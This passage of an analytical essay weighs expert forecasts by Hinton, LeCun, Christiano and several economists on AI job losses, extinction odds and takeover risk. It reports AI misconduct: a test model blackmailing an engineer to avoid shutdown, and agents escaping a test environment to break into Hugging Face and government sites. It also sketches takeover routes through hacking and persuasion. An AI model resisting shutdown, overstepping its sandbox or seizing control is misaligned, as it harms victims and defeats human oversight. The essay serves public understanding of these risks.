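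LeCun went further in May, calling the idea that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He again left the subject to economists and then gave his own reasons. He said that new technologies have taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains and that there is "nothing qualitatively different" about this one.

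Some of LeCun's argument is defensible. He can tell others to trust economists and still report what economists think, and the long delay between an invention and its effect on productivity is a familiar theme in economic history. But a delay of 15 years is a reason to expect job losses later, not to rule them out. LeCun also breaks his own rule about trusting economists when he says "never" and "ridiculously stupid", because the economists he recommends are much less confident.

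One of his reasons does fall within his field. He told Axios that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" and that human-level AI is a long way off. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) describes this as the basis of his dismissal. If he is right, AI can't replace most office workers in the next few years. His argument would be stronger if he had relied on this reason and left the history of labour markets to others.

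He also told readers to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have an interest in exaggerating what their products can do. That's a good reason for suspicion, though it doesn't apply to Hinton, who left Google. LeCun has an interest too, since his company is building an alternative to the language models that those companies sell.

### What the five economists have found

Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, comes closest to LeCun on what AI will achieve soon. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates the gain in productivity from two quantities, the share of the economy's work that AI will take over or assist and the saving on that work. He assumes that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks and that using it will be profitable in 23% of those within ten years. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, the gain is

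0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.66% over the whole decade.

Aghion, a 2025 Nobel laureate, and Simon Bunel used the same method as Acemoglu but chose different values from the research literature. Their median estimate was an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth per year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. So LeCun's advice to listen to the economists doesn't settle which estimate to believe.

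Aghion and Acemoglu also differ on how automation affects jobs. Aghion and his colleagues found that French factories that automated later employed more people, because they became more competitive and sold more. Some of those sales may have come at the expense of rivals who then cut jobs. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied whole local economies in the United States and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. In later work, they attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation, which reduced the relative pay of workers whose tasks machines took over.

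Autor's research supports both optimism and worry. He and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940, which is good evidence that new work appears. But in their research on trade, Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that towns which lost factories to Chinese competition still had fewer people working more than a decade later. LeCun speaks of "temporary shifts" in employment, but a shift that long is effectively permanent for someone who is fifty when the factory closes.

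Brynjolfsson and McAfee have long been more worried about technology and jobs than LeCun's use of their names suggests. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), they argued that computers were improving faster than many workers could adapt, and that this helped explain the weak jobs recovery after the financial crisis. Brynjolfsson has since produced some of the most widely discussed evidence that AI is already hurting young workers.

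None of these findings is a forecast of mass unemployment, so LeCun is right that the people he names don't support Hinton's view. But they don't support LeCun's own "never" either. Most of them study who loses when technology changes, and for how long, even if total employment doesn't fall.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. They revised the figure to 16% that November. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20% from its peak, while employment of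 older workers in exposed occupations held steady or grew.

The study compares workers within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of a struggling firm cutting hiring everywhere, but not the effect of a shock that hits only certain occupations. Technology companies, for example, hired far too many programmers during the pandemic, and interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern after leaving out computing jobs and technology firms, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

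Remote work is another possible cause. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that those who sat in the same building as their team received about a fifth more comments on their code. The advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. If beginners learn less at home, firms have a reason to hire people who already know the job. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. But the Stanford study also found the decline among young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do remotely. Remote work may explain part of the fall, especially in software, but probably not all of it.

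Broader statistics from early 2026 look much calmer.

| Measure (United States) | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 4.3% in March 2026 | Capacity |
| Rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs in exposed occupations | Down about 14% | Capacity, from Anthropic's tracker |
| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | 6.4% in March 2026, down from 9.2% in September 2025 | Angelo |
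| Graduates who found work within three months | 77% of the class of 2025, up from 63.3% a year earlier | Angelo, from ZipRecruiter |

Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, treats the last two figures as a sign that fears about entry-level work go beyond what the data support. The figures are encouraging, but they measure something different from the Stanford study. Most people aged 20 to 24 don't have a degree, and a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking.

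As evidence for the other side, Fortune mentions a fall of roughly 30% in job openings since ChatGPT appeared. Openings had already peaked in March 2022, the month interest rates began to rise, so the fall can't be entirely due to AI.

A Danish study is harder for Hinton to explain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect larger than about 1% on either. Danish firms may have been slow to reorganise, and AI systems have improved greatly since 2024. The evidence so far fits a limited loss of openings for beginners, and a general collapse in employment would have been hard to miss.

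### If machines come to do most mental work

In response to this history, Hinton says the Industrial Revolution made human strength "more or less irrelevant" and that AI will do the same to intelligence, as eWeek's *A Stark Warning* reports. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed their minds. If machines also think better and more cheaply, it isn't clear what work people would move to next. Amodei makes a similar assumption when he calls AI a "general labour substitute for humans".

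This is the best reply to LeCun, because it explains why his historical rule might stop working. In every earlier case, people kept a large advantage over machines in most mental tasks, so we can't infer from those cases what will happen once that advantage is gone. The economist Wassily Leontief made this point in 1983 by comparing workers to horses. For a long time, new technology left horses with plenty of work. Once engines could do nearly all of it, the number of American horses fell from over 20 million to about 3 million in roughly forty years.

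But the reply works only if AI will do most mental work, which is a claim about capability. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Thompson gives evidence on both sides of a related question, whether AI will soon be able to improve itself. Anthropic's engineers each contribute at least eight times as much code as they did before they had the company's coding tool. But an international team found in July 2026 that AI agents couldn't tell when they had adequately solved a research problem, and found much the same with newer models in September.

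Companies improve their AI models largely by letting them practise tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs. A hiring decision is harder to check, because a manager may not learn for years whether it was good. This suggests that AI may master some office work long before the rest. Hinton and LeCun are both experts on these questions, and economists should listen to them.

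Even if the premise is true, mass unemployment may not follow. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, if computing power stays scarce, firms may use it where it earns most and pay people to do the rest. But those wages could be too low to cover the rent. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages in their model can keep rising as long as there are always some harder tasks that machines can't yet do, but eventually collapse if machines can do every task.

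### Combining the two kinds of knowledge

Ballantyne allows experts to make conditional claims, and here the condition and the consequence belong to different people. Let C stand for AI being able to do most mental work cheaply and reliably by 2035, and U for several years of unemployment above 15%. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

AI researchers are the people to ask about P(C), and economists about the other two probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that economists put the chance of U at 40% if C happens and 2% if it doesn't. A sceptic like LeCun who gives C a 10% chance should then put the chance of U at about 6%. Someone who shares Hinton's expectations and gives C a 60% chance should put it at about 25%. These estimates differ by a factor of about four, even though both use the same economic assumptions.

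Economists know far more about the last probability than about the middle one. They can learn from the history of automation what happens when machines take over some tasks, but they have only theory for a world where machines do most mental work, and neither Hinton nor LeCun can narrow the estimate for them. If economists could place the 40% only somewhere between 10% and 80%, the person who gives C a 60% chance would end up with a forecast anywhere from about 7% to 49%.

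AI researchers also have to state the condition in a form that economists can use. "AI will be smarter than us" is too vague, because an economist needs to know which tasks a system will be able to do and when, how often it will fail and what it will cost to run. Acemoglu's estimate depends on this kind of information. He took his figure for the share of tasks that AI could affect from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, and his figure for how many would be profitable to automate from research on computer vision. Both may now be too low. An economist who relies on an old capability estimate can be as wrong as a computer scientist who knows no economics, and LeCun's rule does not prevent that.

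Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, tried to combine the two kinds of knowledge in 2013. They asked AI researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then used the answers to estimate the risk to the rest of a list of 702. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. By 2023, the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

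That doesn't quite refute Frey and Osborne, who had estimated what machines could do, not what firms would do. But in 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn found a problem with their method. Frey and Osborne had consulted the right experts but asked them about whole occupations. People with the same job title do different things, and many spend much of the day on tasks that are hard to automate. When Arntz and her colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers reported, the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

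### How well economists forecast

A user who disagreed with LeCun quoted the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. LeCun answered, correctly, that one laureate's mistake doesn't make all economists wrong. But economists in general have a poor record of predicting sudden changes. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, and found that the average forecast in April of the year before had predicted only five of them.

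Economists have also been too pessimistic about jobs. After Brynjolfsson and McAfee published *Race Against the Machine*, American unemployment fell from about 9% to 3.5% by the end of 2019. They had not predicted a particular rate, and their concern about who gains from technology may still be right, but a reader who took the book as a warning of lasting joblessness would have been wrong for at least eight years.

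The economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made much the same forecasts about AI as its computer scientists did, so LeCun can't claim that economists forecast it more accurately. Their advantage is knowing what happened to workers in earlier cases and why, which helps with the conditional question even if it doesn't make them good at predicting dates.

Some economists are also frightened. In the November 2026 discussion with Bernstein and Krugman, Jason Furman worried that companies would lay people off in a recession and never hire them back because AI could do the work. "That terrifies me," he said. There is a precedent: Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the routine jobs the American economy has lost since the 1980s disappeared in and around recessions. If Furman is right, employment could look healthy for years and then fall within months, with little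 warning from today's reassuring figures.

Furman and Krugman both questioned their own judgment about whether there was a bubble. Furman recalled calling Tesla a bubble in 2017. More usefully, Brynjolfsson has publicly bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029. The result won't settle the argument about jobs, because productivity can rise quickly whether firms are hiring or laying people off.

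## Hinton's forecasts of extinction and of an AI disaster

Hinton thinks AI could kill everyone, which worries him more than unemployment. On 8 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. The next day, a BBC presenter asked Hinton whether he agreed that the chance of extinction within ten years was above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

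That week millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed. Hinton has given such odds for years. Most of his figures lie between 10% and 20%, but he has attached them to different events and periods.

### What the figures describe

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he spoke so vaguely about AI's risks that it is hard to derive a forecast from his remarks. He told *MIT Technology Review* that optimists put the chance of something bad, such as a relative falling seriously ill, at 5%, while mildly depressed people say about 40% and are usually right. He said he was mildly depressed himself, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence*.

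By December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, up from an earlier 10% for a catastrophe, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, quotes a personal figure of more than 50% that he gave the same year. In April 2025 he put the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10% to 20%, which TechSpot quotes him calling "just a wild guess". He repeated the takeover figure on CNN that December, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026*.

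| When | Event | Period | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | A catastrophe for humanity | Not stated | 10% | Magyar Nemzet |
| 2024 | "The existential threat" | Not stated | More than 50% | If Anyone Builds It |
| December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | Magyar Nemzet |
| April 2025 | AI systems take over | Not stated | 10% to 20% | TechSpot |
| July 2025 | A catastrophe, then the death of everyone | 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
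| December 2025 | AI takes over the world | Not stated | 10% to 20% | Storyboard18 |
| September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" | NDTV Profit |

In the July 2025 interview, Hinton and the interviewer applied the same 20% figure to two different events within a minute. The interviewer first asked about a 20% chance of "something catastrophic happening to humanity", and Hinton more or less agreed. They then settled on a 20% chance that AI "devours all of us", a much worse event.

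Takeover and extinction also need separate probabilities, because AI systems could take control and leave people alive, and people could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone without an AI takeover. If Hinton meant the same 10% to 20% for both, he would be implying that the two almost always go together, or that takeover without extinction is about as likely as extinction without takeover. More likely, he has one level of worry and uses the same range for whatever bad outcome the interviewer mentions.

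The two forecasts also cover different periods. His 2024 range, which started at 10%, was for thirty years, while his 2026 figure of 10% was for ten. If the risk stayed constant, a 10% chance in each decade would add up to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years. On that reading, he became more worried between 2024 and 2026 even though he gave a lower number.

The risk may not be constant, though. If most of the danger comes when AI first surpasses people, a shorter period brings that danger sooner but doesn't increase it. Hinton's remarks fit this view better. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. He didn't say whether he had also changed his mind about how likely it was to end badly.

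### Hinton's gut and other people's opinions

In the July 2025 interview, Hinton said of his estimates that "these numbers are all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to make them. But NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he told the BBC it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk of only 1%. It's not obvious how he can rule out 1% if nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, unless he means that nobody should be that confident of survival.

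In 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He reached his estimate of 10% to 20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

This is a respectable way to form an opinion, because someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues has a reason to move towards their view. It is also more modest than most of what Hinton's critics accuse him of. The adjustment is large, however. If his own figure were 50% and his colleagues' average were 5%, he would have to give his own view a weight of only about 22% to arrive at 15%, since 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 15.

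Readers who hear 10% to 20% from Hinton and less than 1% from LeCun may settle on a figure in between. But Hinton has probably already allowed for LeCun's view, in which case they count it twice. Hinton's own impression would be more useful to them than the blended figure, provided he labelled it as such. The campaign website does print his higher figure, but without his reason for normally giving a lower one.

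"Everybody I know" is also a particular group, which in Hinton's case includes a great many AI researchers and presumably far fewer people who study how states and economies survive shocks. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question, and three said no. Five people are too small a sample to prove much, but Hinton's average would have been different if he had known a different group of people.

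Hinton gives numerical forecasts, but his arguments are mostly about how AI systems behave. He relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives an AI agent a reason to seek more power. He mentions a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to switch it off. This happened in a test for which Anthropic had invented the engineer and the compromising emails, but it is still evidence about how such systems may act.

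Hinton has less to offer on whether people could keep control. He often says he knows of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. But politicians control physicists who are much cleverer than they are, because power also depends on money, law and soldiers. Hinton could fairly reply that the difference in intelligence between a politician and the cleverest physicist is slight compared with the difference between people and a superintelligent machine. By the same reasoning, though, the mother and baby don't tell us much either.

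### Multiplying the four parts

A more explicit estimate would give each part of the forecast its own probability. Let C mean that within thirty years AI becomes able to overpower humanity, B that some such system tries, R that the human response fails, and O that everyone then dies. All the numbers here are invented, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With C at 0.8, B at 0.4, R at 0.5 and O at 0.6,

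P(extinction) = 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.096,

or about 10%. The first three factors alone give the chance of a takeover, which is 16%. A forecaster who works this way can't use the same number for takeover and extinction without noticing.

Now suppose that three people agree completely about the machines and differ only about people and consequences.

| | Capability × behaviour | Response fails | Everyone dies | Total |
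|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| Middling | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9.6% |
| Gloomy | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 17.9% |

Nobody in the table holds an extreme view, yet the gloomy total is six times the hopeful one. The hopeful total is close to the 3% that the AI experts in the persuasion tournament gave for extinction by 2100, and the gloomy one is near the top of Hinton's range. Hinton could therefore be right about everything within his own field and still give an estimate that is several times too high or too low.

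A well-known objection to calculations like this is that breaking an event into enough steps, and assigning each a modest-looking probability, makes the total tiny whatever the event is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver imagined six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Raising the probability of each of six steps from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the total from 12% to 53%.

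People misjudge the later steps because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. Candidates who have survived three stages are stronger on average than those who started. Likewise, if an AI system can overpower humanity and is trying to, its makers have already failed to notice or prevent a great deal, so the response will probably fail more often than in an average emergency. There may also be many attempts. If people stop each one 95% of the time, and there are twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

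The bias can also push estimates up. Someone who expects disaster can leave out a step at which things might go well, or give every step too high a probability because the story is vivid. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through six steps with unusual care, and in 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. Writing out the steps didn't make his estimate stable, but it let other people see which step they disagreed with, which they can't do with Hinton's gut feeling.

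### Whether governments should use the numbers

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the estimates have no reliable basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and observation, but there is no comparable theory of how AI would end humanity. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

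They don't think a good forecasting record solves this, since scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate the probability of very rare events. They also suspect that AI safety specialists' estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to enter that field. Finally, they argue that a government that restricts what people may build or do owes them reasons they can examine, not a scientist's private hunch.

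Hinton has conceded much of this by calling his figures gut feelings. The usual reply is that a government has to decide anyway, and if it lets companies carry on as they are, it is implicitly estimating that the risk is small. Scott Alexander made a related point on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He argued that a number is often just a clearer way of saying how likely something seems, and that people who refuse to give one still have to use words like "unlikely".

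How much the risk estimate matters depends on what the government wants to do. A measure that would remove a tenth of the risk has a one in a hundred chance of preventing extinction if the risk is 10%, but only a one in ten thousand chance if the risk is 0.1%. Making companies report accidents is a small enough burden to be worth it in either case. Stopping the training of new models for years would be a very large burden, and whether it is worth it could easily depend on which estimate is right.

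Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should start with measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. They are less convincing about expensive measures, which a government can't decide on without forming some view of the risk. It would do better to ask different people for separate estimates of the four parts than to ask one famous scientist for an overall estimate.

Hinton's favourite policy is an agency like the one that approves drugs in the United States. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that companies should have to give "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. A company could provide such evidence for harms like wrong medical advice or help with fraud, but not for extinction, if Hinton is right that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of it. The regulator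 would then have to refuse every powerful model or leave extinction out of the test.

### A Chernobyl by the end of 2027

We will be able to check Hinton's forecast of a smaller disaster. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as telling the *Guardian*, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates the interview to 3 November 2026, so the forecast covers about fourteen months.

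This time he gave no probability and said that it will happen. That is odd in someone who calls his extinction figures guesses, because an attack on a power grid depends at least as much on things outside his field. The expert panel's 62% chance of a serious AI disaster by 2050, spread evenly over the years, comes to between 4% and 5% in any fourteen months. The risk may well be higher than average now because AI is advancing quickly, but 5% is still far below the near-certainty that "we'll see" implies.

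Some people in the AI industry also expect a disaster. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relays an Axios report from October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for a first AI disaster. The specialists Axios spoke to expected one within six to twelve months, most likely a large cyberattack on banks, the internet, electricity or water. They may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they are mostly experts on AI rather than on the systems it might attack.

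News outlets reporting the interview disagree on what Hinton predicted. NDTV describes a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), on the Hungarian news site 444, describes a worldwide power cut, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. No single grid supplies the whole world, so a worldwide power cut would require many successful attacks at once, while a temporary blackout in one city would fit NDTV's version. Anyone could therefore claim that he had been right or wrong by choosing a translation.

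A fair test needs more specific terms. One version would be that by 31 December 2027, an attack will either cut off electricity to at least ten million people for a day or stop a major country's payments for a week. AI systems would have to carry out the main steps, whether or not a person ordered the attack, and an official investigation would have to confirm their role. Otherwise, an attack would count even if a criminal had only used a chatbot to improve an email.

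Earlier failures show how demanding that is. When hackers attacked Ukraine's grid in December 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world, but most banks were working again within days. Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. That outage was large enough, but a failure to control voltage caused it, and operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. Hinton's belief that society could recover from such an event looks well founded, but his confidence that attackers will soon do much better than they ever have is harder to support.

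Hinton thinks the summer's incidents point toward an AI disaster. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that Hinton compared the incident to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. UNIAN reports that OpenAI's models also broke into Australia's health ministry and attacked American government websites.

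These incidents are strong evidence about capability and behaviour, because large numbers of AI systems broke into a company without being told to. They are much weaker evidence about whether a grid operator would lose control. The victim, Hugging Face, did respond, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. But according to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That delay should worry a power company, because a company can't call off its agents if it doesn't know they are attacking somebody.

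Chernobyl did make governments pay attention, and within five months they had agreed on a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents to one another. But after the earlier accident at Three Mile Island, where nobody died of radiation, the American regulator had already tightened its rules and the industry had set up a body to inspect its own plants. So policy may change without a disaster as severe as Chernobyl, and Hinton's claim that world leaders (other than Trump, he says) will "sit up and take notice" of one is a separate forecast that could fail even if the blackout happens.

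Hinton made the same prediction to Channel 4 News without naming a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. The *Guardian* version is better because it includes a date, without which the prediction could never be proved wrong. Hinton deserves some credit for risking another dated forecast after the one he made about radiology.

### Christiano's takeover estimates

In November 2026 Hinton began to rely on a forecast by Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing body. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

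In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could give precise or stable estimates. His reasons were that companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress enormously, and that they train agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide their actions.

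Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series named after Hinton. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes the first, which he began by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". After a takeover, he said, even an American president could no more stop the AI systems than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expected the real chance to be lower because they won't go that fast, but he didn't give a number.

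Christiano's 50% estimate was conditional on a reckless pace, so it should not be reported as a 50% chance of takeover in three years. He also added that any number is only somebody's opinion. He may well have become more worried since September. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating, from 50% to about two-thirds, with low confidence. If all of the risk came through that acceleration, his 15% estimate would become 20%.

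Only some of Hinton's evidence is easy for others to check. He cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now manage around 40%. He also said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish the results. Listeners have to take his word for this, as he himself complained.

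Hinton introduced the first lecture and described its effect on him two days later, in remarks reported in Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026). He said he had been scaring other people by telling them that AI might become smarter than us within ten years, and that Christiano was now saying it "might happen in the next 18 months", which Hinton found terrifying. He planned to tell a group of government leaders about this that Friday. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) also reports the plan.

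Hinton's summary is accurate but incomplete. In his second lecture Christiano spoke of "material risk even within the next six to 18 months", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But Hinton's ten-year figure referred to machines becoming smarter than people, while Christiano's risk is that they take over, which is a later and less certain step. Hinton also leaves out the probability. Christiano's September figures imply roughly a 7% chance within eighteen months, interpolating linearly between 4% after one year and 15% after three. A 7% chance of losing control of the world is terrifying, but a prime minister may take "might happen in the next 18 months" to mean something much more likely.

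### Is this the right kind of deference?

Levy and Varley say that a justified trespasser must know how to defer, and to whom. Hinton has chosen well in deferring to Christiano on how AI systems will behave. Christiano has worked for a decade on whether AI systems will do what people want, while Hinton told the Toronto audience that he had spent most of his career making neural networks more intelligent. Hinton also says openly whose view he is passing on.

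Christiano wasn't an obvious alarmist, either. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people could make it safe, so his alarm counts for more. His one famous miss also underestimated AI. Early in 2022 he gave it an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. That isn't much of a forecasting record, but it doesn't suggest that he habitually exaggerates what AI will do.

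Hinton's appeal to Christiano has the same weak point as his own forecasts. Whether AI systems could overpower a government depends on armies, power supplies, police and the people who run them. Christiano spent much of his second lecture on how a takeover might unfold through hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons, and why it would be hard to switch the systems off. He has worked in government, so he knows more than Hinton about one part of this question. But he is also a computer scientist, and citing him doesn't give Hinton authority in political science.

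Hinton's alarm in November is not independent support for Christiano's. Hinton co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which organises the lectures, and he says he learned the shorter timescale there. An official who hears the same warning from Christiano and then from Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has heard one argument twice. Infobae, citing Gizmodo, mentions a more cynical worry that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so. Gizmodo itself thought it would be cynical to leave it at that. Christiano's caveats are a better guide to how far to trust him, but Hinton's version omits them.

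### The briefing in Dublin

On Friday 13 November the leaders of the European Union's 27 countries met in Dublin and, for the first time, discussed AI as a subject of its own. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had invited two outsiders to open the session. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, was to speak about competitiveness and Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and Hinton, according to Freedom Bunker, about AI's impact on society, security and international governance.

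Hardly any of that is about neural networks. Costa had asked Hinton mainly about response and outcome, which encouraged him to trespass. Hinton could still have handled it well. He could have explained what AI systems did over the summer and what Christiano expects them to do next, then given the 4% and the 15% and warned that they aren't based on any model. After that, he could have said that the leaders' own officials know more than he does about keeping a country running.

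NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) reports that Hinton took part in the session on society and safety, and that the leaders discussed jobs, democracy and international cooperation on advanced systems. The meeting shows that some of the people he wants to alert were already paying attention, before any AI disaster like Chernobyl. The leaders return to the subject on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Both outsiders in Dublin came from the AI world, so Costa might consider inviting someone from another field, such as a person who runs a power grid.

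## LeCun's case that AI will not seek to dominate

A month before Hinton briefed Europe's leaders in Dublin, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

LeCun's reasons have hardly changed since 2019. He thinks animals seek dominance because they evolved to, not because they are intelligent. He also thinks engineers can build AI systems that pursue, within limits, only the objectives people set. He expects engineers to make these systems safe through gradual improvement, as they did with aircraft. Skill in training neural networks isn't enough to show whether he is right about any of these claims.

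### Elephants, orangutans and hyenas

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them. They say people associate intelligence with power because it helped our primate ancestors rise in their groups. They also argue that AI systems had no need to develop a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun adds that baboons, chimpanzees and wolves want to dominate, but orangutans, which are nearly as smart as humans, don't.

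Biologists who study animal societies can test LeCun's argument, and they would probably accept part of it. LeCun and Zador mention that female Asian elephants have no clear dominance hierarchy. Female African savannah elephants do have one, and they are not thought to be much more intelligent, so intelligence alone can't explain dominance. Shermin de Silva, Volker Schmid and George Wittemyer compared the two species in 2017 and linked the difference to food. The Asian elephants lived where food was more plentiful, so they had less to compete for. But if animals dominate each other partly to get scarce resources, a machine that needs scarce resources for its work might have a similar reason to dominate.

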